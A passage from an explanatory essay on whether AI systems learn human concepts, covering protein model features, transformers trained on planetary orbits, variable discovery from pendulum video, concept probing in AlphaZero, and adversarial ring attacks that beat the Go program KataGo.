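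Some of the other four-fifths correspond to biology that is missing from the list. One unlabelled ESM-2 feature detects a known type of spiral structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate, and *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for features that match local shapes. Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of 1,200 features, then use them to predict how active each feature would be on new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. The sample included labelled features, but how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well its description worked, so people can apparently put many of the unlabelled features into words.

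Others may be accidents of the autoencoder, and a few may be discoveries. In the two confirmed cases, a feature matched a concept biologists already had and revealed a label missing from one database. One feature, which marks a known pattern called the Nudix box, was strongly active on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein. A second feature led to a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes in the same way. A third suggested new binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but nobody had tested these in the laboratory. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise treat useful features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. None of these studies confirms a feature for a biological concept that people lacked.

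The way researchers name features could hide such a concept. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, its version of the ESM-C model, with an atlas of proteins (Biohub, 2026). Biohub uses an automated system to describe about 16,000 features by mapping them onto known biology in protein databases. If a feature marked something new, this system might name it after the nearest familiar thing.

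The atlas could also provide a harder test of shared concepts, because family resemblance couldn't explain a feature that is active on two unrelated proteins with the same function. The atlas arranges 6.8 billion proteins by their features, and according to Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, this can reveal links between proteins that evolved the same characteristics independently.

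### Genomes, and a name that only partly fits

Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across all forms of life, though people chose and curated the genomes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model has features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, for the sites where proteins attach to DNA to switch genes on or off, and for *prophages*, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) reports features for such attachment sites even in a small model.

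*LAMBDA*, a set of benchmark tasks for finding prophages, has since independently tested the prophage feature on new bacterial genomes. The feature was active only where there was a prophage in some genomes, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2 and designed to find prophages scored 0.680. The feature therefore carries real information about prophages, but a biologist who took its name literally would be wrong about some genomes and could not tell from the name which ones.

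## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's force

Planetary motion is a cleaner test than proteins. Biologists don't have a complete list of the concepts a protein model should contain, so a feature without a name could be a mistake or a discovery. For orbits, physicists have known Newton's law of gravitation for more than three centuries, and it involves only two masses and a distance, so researchers can train a model on orbits and compare what it learned with that law.

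### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who has watched a planet for long enough can fit the ellipse, work out how fast the planet travels around it, and read off future positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the Sun and the planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, and two recent positions are then enough to calculate the next one:

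next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Repeating this step many times traces out Kepler's ellipse.

The two methods make the same predictions for one planet and one star, but their predictions differ when there is another body. Suppose a planet is 1 unit from its star, which gives it an acceleration of 1. A second, identical star, 2 units away on the planet's other side, pulls it the opposite way with a quarter of the strength. Newton's method subtracts the second pull from the first and gets an acceleration of 3/4, but the fitted ellipse cannot account for the second star. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers used Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot.

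Recording the same motion for longer doesn't necessarily show which law produced it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. They choose units in which both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1. An object circling at that distance follows the same path at the same speed under either law, so even a perfect recording fits both. But an object released from rest at a distance of 2 accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like pull. In their example with noisy measurements, the chance of choosing the wrong law is 50 percent after any number of circular orbits, but about 25 percent after one release and 0.3 percent after sixteen.

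### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a general-purpose network learns from orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each position from the earlier ones. The training data contained no text or labels, but people chose the law of motion, the coordinates and the range of orbits.

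The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data. Planets barely move between readings, so a stricter test is to compare the model with a guess that the planet stays where it is. The model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the guess's error when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

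To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model learns something new. A few examples always fit many possible rules, so the rule a model learns from them depends on its inductive bias. They invented a quantity that depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the variables Newton's theory needs. They then *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further) on 100 examples of that quantity and recorded its predictions for other orbits. They did this with 100 such sets of examples, starting from the original model each time.

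If the transformer organised orbits by Newton's variables, it should give nearly the same prediction every time for two cases with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities. The comparison was an "oracle", a simple model given those variables directly. The transformer often gave different predictions for nearly identical cases and similar predictions for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1 percent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The program looked for a formula linking the model's predictions to the masses and the distance.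 Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula contains neither the distance to the star nor its mass. When the researchers did the same with the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

However, the oracle had an advantage because it received each planet's mass, which the transformer couldn't infer. The force is proportional to that mass, but in these simulations the planets don't pull on one another and the star hardly moves, so a planet's mass has no detectable effect on the recorded positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the first test they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the masses, and in the second they included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where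 both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The formula this time was m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it does weaken with distance.

A bigger limitation is that a model could predict the training data without computing a force. Vafa and colleagues calculated the paths from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so a model needed only an ellipse for each planet.

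A smaller test used three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, not labeled as forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so even a model that can name a human concept may not apply it where it would help.

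### The same test on a line and a board

The researchers repeated the inductive bias probe on two simpler worlds. In one, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the model receives only the moves. The other is Othello, in which two players place black and white pieces on an 8 by 8 board, and the model receives only the squares they choose. After training, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9 percent of the time in Othello.

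The probe gives two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether the model treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same position, and the second measures whether it tells different positions apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the line, and 0.70 and 0.62 in Othello. A transformer that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these scores, learning to predict moves had not made the model better at recognizing which sequences lead to the same position.

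Part of the reason is that many different boards allow the same next moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. It apparently retained enough information about the board to predict legal moves but represented much of the rest imprecisely. Its training still taught it something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to tell which colour had more pieces, the one trained to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent.

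### Was the force there all along?

Fine-tuning changes the network being measured, so *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept the trained network fixed and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression on the first probe's output gave a formula with Newton's 1/r² term, plus a remainder that isn't part of his law.

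Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the later layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and they argue that such narrow data caused the network to lose information that was no longer needed.

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have a concept it hadn't learned. In simulations of a supernova, the networks predicted the explosion badly, and linear probes found almost no trace of its internal energy. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned to predict internal energy during the fine-tuning itself.

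As with any probe, the correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the orbit model uses the force to predict orbits, or would build on it when learning a new task. A physicist who saw forces from only one star would learn nothing about how force depends on the star's mass, but would still use distance. The network stopped using distance, which suggests that although a probe could extract the force from it, the network didn't build on it when learning. The probe was also off by about 25 percent on average, a large error for such a simple law.

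### How a shorter memory brings out the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take for a transformer to learn Newton's variables. They made three changes, each adding an inductive bias.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. A linear probe on the trained network's representations of the bins recovered only 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinate. This imprecision makes it hard to calculate distances and any force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which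 makes nearby points similar from the start.

That created a new problem, because small errors grow when each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Over a long path, the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

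Neither change made the network Newtonian. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes recovered the ellipse's length, width and orientation with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. The third change limited the network to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's method needs. R² then rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

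Both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, but the variables they used also depended on the length of their memory, because the orbits can be described well in two ways. Different stretches of one orbit share the ellipse and the planet's timing on it, so the theorem about natural latents gives good reason to expect a learner with a long memory to find them. The long-memory network did find them, and they are human concepts, the same variables Kepler used.

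The network with the long memory also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two. Anyone who kept only the most accurate model would therefore have discarded the one that calculated Newton's force.

People's knowledge of physics also influenced the result. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) similarly reports that models without built-in structure couldn't infer the true dynamics from recorded paths alone and failed when a physical parameter changed. Once people supplied a modest amount of structure, including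 separate channels for conserving and losing energy, the data determined the rest.

Even the Newton-like network may have learned less than Newton's law. All its orbits were around a star of the same strength, so the pull depended only on where the planet was. In the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, where stars differ in mass, two positions wouldn't be enough to work out the pull. The network could have learned a map of the acceleration around one star without learning that every mass attracts every other. If a second star appeared, that map would be no more useful than an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would handle unfamiliar situations better.

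### Four variables, two of them a mystery

The orbit models used variables that have names, but in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a program only raw video and had it choose its own variables. One of the videos shows a double pendulum, one swinging arm hung from the end of another. Physicists describe its motion with four numbers: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. A single video frame contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the arms are moving.

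The program first trains a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing everything through a shorter list of numbers. It then estimates how many independent variables the list contains by treating each list as a point and counting its neighbours. Doubling a small radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours if there are two variables, and sixteen times as many if there are four. A second network then compresses the list to that number of variables.

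For the double pendulum, the estimated number of variables was 4.7. Chen and colleagues rounded this to the nearest even number, 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs, so this step also relied on some human physics. The four variables were enough to predict the video. But according to Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team worked, two of them corresponded only loosely to the angles of the arms, and nobody could identify the other two. The team tried velocities, energies and various combinations without finding a good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

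Chen and colleagues also trained another small network to translate the four variables into familiar ones. It recovered each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees on average, but its errors for angular velocity were much larger. The four variables therefore contain much of the information about the angles and velocities, but mixed together. This mixing is to be expected, because any reversible mixture of the two angles and two velocities describes the pendulum just as completely, and the training didn't reward the program for keeping an angle separate from a velocity.

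This is a small case of ontology mismatch. Translation is possible, but it requires a trained network and many labelled examples, and the result is only approximate. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later project, made such variables more orderly by requiring them to change smoothly as the system moves. Without that requirement, their values often jumped. As with the orbits, the data determined how many variables the model needed, while the model's design strongly influenced which ones it used.

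### Do two physics models find the same theory?

Restarting Chen's program changed its variables. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether independently trained physics models disagree more generally, using up to 1,000 copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points. The networks had to predict accelerations in systems such as a spring, a pendulum and a body under gravity. For each system, a network learned one quantity that wasn't defined in advance, then combined 172 expressions built from that quantity and the system's position and velocity.

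Physicists have two standard choices for such a quantity. In simple systems, the *Hamiltonian* is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, while the *Lagrangian* is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. More than 90 percent of the networks trained only on the spring and the pendulum learned something like a Hamiltonian. Once the training included harder systems, most learned something closer to a Lagrangian. The internal activity of different networks was also strongly correlated, and Fu and colleagues concluded, with caveats, that two AI scientists do agree.

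These findings have substantial caveats. Fu and colleagues summarised each network's activity by its main pattern of variation, which for the simple systems was mostly the true acceleration. All the successful networks predicted the acceleration correctly, so they were bound to agree on it. The weights they gave to individual expressions varied widely. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the shift to the Lagrangian wasn't very surprising either, because the Hamiltonian method doesn't work in the coordinates they chose for the harder systems. These networks also received position, velocity and a menu of expressions that included the Lagrangian solution, whereas Chen's program started from pixels and could use any variables.

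### Narrow data, or a limit of prediction?

The orbit results come from small models trained on one narrow task, so they may tell us little about larger models trained on many. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. If so, a model that has to predict planets, pendulums and fluids might need force or energy. The networks of Fu and colleagues give this some support. As one of them was trained on more systems, the number of expressions it relied on for the spring fell from 20 to 6, and it used almost the same few for all four systems. The representations of the materials models in the previous section also became more alike as predictions improved.

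*Physics Steering* (2025) examines Walrus, a larger model that learned to predict many kinds of physical simulation. The researchers compared the network's internal activity in two contrasting physical regimes and took the difference as a direction that represented a concept. They report that such directions transfer between unrelated physical systems, as one would expect if the model had concepts more general than any one simulation.

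But broader training doesn't reliably teach models general physics. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical dynamics under 25 sets of conditions. Larger models and more complex data improved some results but didn't consistently raise performance under unfamiliar conditions.

The other reading is that accurate prediction alone doesn't lead models to human concepts, and the evidence supports this well for narrow tasks. Chen's program predicted the pendulum with different variables after every restart, and Liu's most accurate network tracked ellipses. Wider experience might still favour force. A fairer test would train a model with a long memory on systems with varying numbers of stars, planets and moons that all pull on one another, so that no fixed ellipse could describe the orbits. If the model still came to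 rely on force, the physical systems themselves, rather than a limit on its memory, would mostly explain why.

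## AlphaZero and KataGo: which human concepts self-taught players learn and miss

The orbit models could succeed with a single ellipse because their data contained so few kinds of motion. Board games produce far more variety. Most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so a program can't play well just by storing the right replies. Chess players have also spent centuries naming what matters on the board, which gives researchers a long list of human concepts to look for in a program that taught itself.

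### How AlphaZero learns chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a score for the current position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search procedure, *Monte Carlo tree search*, simulates possible continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and uses the network's scores to judge the resulting positions.

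The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. Training uses the search to correct it. Suppose the network gives a 50 percent probability to capturing a knight and 5 percent to a quiet king move. The search simulates 800 continuations, and because the capture turns out to lose a queen, 600 of them begin with the king move. Training then moves the network's probability for the king move towards 75 percent, and its score for each position towards the final result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

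AlphaZero receives no human games, only the rules of a game that people invented. Its input also has a separate grid for each type of piece, so it doesn't have to discover that bishops and knights are different.

### Probing for chess concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts without human data. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a revised version in 2022.

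The researchers used about 200 concepts. Of these, 93 came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring formula people wrote by hand. The formula has separate components for *material* (the worth of the pieces), *mobility* (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats and so on. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops or could lose to checkmate on the next move.

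To get examples, they took positions from 100,000 human games and had a program calculate each concept's value in each position. The human games served only to test the network. Each of the network's 20 layers represents a position with 16,384 numbers, and with that many to combine, an ordinary linear probe could fit its examples by luck. The researchers therefore used a *sparse* probe, which has to make do with few of them. For a concept that takes a range of values, its weights w and constant b minimise

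average of (c − w·z − b)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

Here c is the concept's true value, z is the layer's list of numbers, and λ sets how much the second term counts. That term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero. The researchers then tested each probe on 30,000 new positions.

They compared every result with two baselines, using the same kind of probe on the raw board and on a network with random weights. The total worth of one player's pieces, for example, is easy to read from the raw board, so finding it in the trained network doesn't show that the network learned it. The difference between the two players' totals became readable only after training.

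One of the most complex concepts was Stockfish's overall score, which combines all its components. Early in training, the probes could barely predict it. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75 percent of the variation. Probes also did well at predicting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate. Because the researchers tested the network without its search, the network itself had to account for a move the opponent hadn't yet played to register the checkmate threat.

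Other concepts were harder to find. The probes did poorly at predicting how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their bishop, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the sparse probe may be part of the reason, since a board has many pawns and the probe can use only a few numbers.

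The researchers repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training to plot what the network had learned, when, and in which layers. Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy usually rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. The bishop pair took longer and was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers (Litman, 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*).

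As AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats first came to resemble Stockfish's and then diverged from it. Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have discarded this information after using it early in training, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also have come to value threats and material differently from Stockfish.

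The probe's largest errors had a clearer explanation. In 12 of these test positions, the probe rated White's chances well above Stockfish's score, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture in progress because its search always continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. The two programs therefore need slightly different concepts of a good position.

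### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's scores

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. For better evidence of use, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own score for a position from a few human concepts. They first used only the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that best predicted the score were close to the values that beginners learn (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), though nobody had given AlphaZero these values.

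The researchers then used six of Stockfish's components to predict AlphaZero's score. Material and *space* (the safe squares a player controls near the centre) became predictive at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility started to matter after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 steps. Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first. *Imbalance*, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, had almost no weight by the end of training, although probes could find it in the early layers. The network seems to represent this human concept, but the concept hardly affects its evaluation of positions.

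Kramnik described a similar order without seeing these results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he attributed to its better grasp of material. In the later pairings, he thought the main difference was in how well the versions understood king safety, especially which attacks would succeed.

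These results are correlations. The concepts predict AlphaZero's score, but the network could be calculating something else that usually occurs with them. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes can't distinguish a concept from something correlated with it, and that no R² threshold establishes that a network has a concept. Changing the network's internal numbers would be a stronger test, but they warn that this could put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output might mean little.

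The reconstructions are also incomplete. When the researchers broke the network's activity into parts without naming them in advance, they could interpret some, such as one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the parts in the later layers remained unexplained. Some may be concepts that people don't have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for such concepts.

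### Two training runs and five centuries of chess

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero, trained from a different random start, and described the development of its concepts as remarkably consistent with the first. The double-pendulum program, by contrast, found new variables after every restart. But both AlphaZeros had the same design and training method, so their agreement could come from either the game or that shared setup.

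Their choice of moves was much less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave the other reply a probability of between 86 and 89 percent. If the replies are equally good, training to win gives a learner no reason to prefer either, whereas the value of a queen affects the result of nearly every game. This roughly fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that learners will agree on what matters to the outcome and differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

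AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety in bits, where 20 equally likely moves give 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86. Recorded human games rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

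The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come mostly from strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a complete beginner. AlphaZero's training also adds random noise to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on every move. Still, people and AlphaZero came to value many of the same things by different routes, which is better evidence for shared concepts than if AlphaZero's play had developed the way human play did.

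### Shuffling the pieces

All of these probes used positions from ordinary chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also used positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. This makes memorised openings useless, but concepts such as control of the centre still apply. The model they studied plays at grandmaster level without search, but it learned from human games, so it is only a comparison for AlphaZero.

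Strong players picked out 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, to illustrate six concepts. The most accurate kind of probe, fitted on ordinary chess, fell from 83.6 percent accuracy on ordinary positions to 72.4 percent on Chess960 positions for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), from 85.7 to 74.6 percent for pawn play in the centre, and from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for control of the centre.

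Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns, and its play does get much worse in Chess960. But the probes were trained only on ordinary positions, which may explain some of their drop in accuracy on Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did no better overall, though they had just 40 examples of each concept.

Accuracy also fell from 70–85 percent in the early layers to 50–65 percent by the fifteenth of 18 layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly alien. That is a strong reading of the evidence, because the last layers select a move, which may no longer require a separate record of who controls the centre.

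### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The clearest case of a self-taught program missing something people understand comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it. A group is *alive* if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does. In almost every game, a strong player has to judge which groups are alive.

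KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns Go through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It contains more human knowledge than AlphaZero because Wu added some hand-designed inputs, including one for *ladders*, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns, but self-taught Go programs handle them badly because the outcome can depend on a single stone dozens of moves away. Wu had to use separate code to supply the outcome to KataGo.

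Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. Training it used about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker plays badly by ordinary standards, and an amateur can beat it. It begins by leaving a small, apparently dead group in KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, and the attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Even someone who had played for only a few months might find a simple move to save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate often collapses one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

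The attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human player. When KataGo searched 10 million continuations, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. So the weakness isn't specific to one network, and people can describe it in ordinary Go terms.

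### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu set a small fraction of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 percent, to start from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it found a slightly different ring that worked.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In one, they ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the latest KataGo and the next KataGo learned to beat that attacker. They then trained a fresh attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions.

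| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Continuations searched per move | Attacker's wins | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Original | 1,600 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
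| May 2024, more such training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. To a person these differences are subtle and make the ring no harder to defend, but training KataGo on one version didn't reliably protect it against another. The defences did make attacks take more computation, especially when KataGo searched a lot. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical.

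For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which represents the board by combining neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new network to professional strength, but ring attacks still beat it.

### A missing concept, or one that fails in rare positions?

According to Tseng and colleagues, the problem is that the best Go programs don't represent circular shapes, which amateurs learn easily. This doesn't mean KataGo lacks the concept of a living group altogether, since it couldn't beat every human player without accurately judging which groups will survive in ordinary games.

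Wang and colleagues tested how much the ring itself mattered by changing one or two stones to break it. The changes left everything else about the position nearly the same, including the best moves, which groups were alive and how many liberties each had. Many versions of KataGo still gave the two boards very different scores. Inside the network, the biggest difference was in two or three of the 256 channels in one layer. An equally small edit to an already broken ring did not produce such a difference in those channels, and training on rings changed the same ones. KataGo's judgement of whether a group is alive therefore depends on whether the ring is intact, which a person would consider irrelevant.

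Wu hypothesizes that KataGo counts some liberties more than once. On his account, the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. The information eventually stops in a group with loose ends, but it keeps circulating in a ring, and the network can't detect that it has already counted the same liberties. It might then rate a ring with six liberties as safe as a group with eighteen. If Wu is right, KataGo's method for judging groups works for almost every shape but fails for rings.

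Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. KataGo's input already includes liberty counts computed by separate code, though the network still has to work out how many liberties a group can gain or lose later. The transformer also failed, even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It could, however, have learned to do so anyway.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause than the network's design. Rings are rare in normal games, and a program playing against itself is unlikely to build one to exploit a weakness both sides share. Misjudging rings therefore hardly affects its results during training. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, found that another kind of Go program, built to work out whether groups can survive, also misjudges rare patterns.

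KataGo seems better described as having a concept that matches ours in ordinary games and fails in rare ones. A person's concept of a living group comes from the capture rule and applies to groups of any shape, including shapes the person has never seen. KataGo's concept seems tied to the shapes that arise in self-play. The natural latents theorem doesn't guarantee that KataGo and people share the concept, because it requires two predictors to agree in every situation, and KataGo and human players disagree about who will win when a group forms a ring.

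KataGo is wrong about the result, so its way of describing Go is worse here, not just different from the human one. That counts against the idea that a learner this capable will find the full human concept without help. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that KataGo never had the experience that would have revealed the difference. This reply is less convincing for the later versions, which trained on many rings and still failed on slightly different ones.

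More search helps KataGo, which suggests that part of the human advantage comes from reasoning about a position rather than relying on a first impression. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions where it had made a losing move after searching 1,600 continuations. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers that trained against more search learned to set deeper traps. In five positions from games against a stronger KataGo, it didn't find the right move even after searching a billion continuations.

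Besides rings, KataGo has trouble with a position that the team constructed by hand, in which Black has several separate groups and two ways to connect each neighbouring pair. Whenever White blocks one connection, Black can win by taking the other. A person can see this principle at once and apply it each time. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40 percent of the time, perhaps because a single lapse over a long sequence of moves is enough to lose.

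The comparison with people is slightly unfair to KataGo, because an attacker could practise against a frozen copy of it for millions of games, which nobody can do with a person. Human players may also have blind spots that such an opponent would find. But once people know about rings, they can deal with a new one without thousands of examples.

AlphaZero may have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a separate project in which an attacker played Go against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it searched 800 continuations per move. McGrath and colleagues tested their chess probes on positions from human games, so a concept that fails only in rare positions would still get a high score. A probe for living groups in KataGo, tested on ordinary Go games, would probably have scored well too.

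## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Rings are a concept that people have and a self-taught program lacks. The reverse case is harder to study, because nobody can write a probe for a concept that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, found a way to search AlphaZero for such concepts, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025. The study is still the most direct test of whether people can learn a self-taught system's own concepts.

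### Finding a concept without a name

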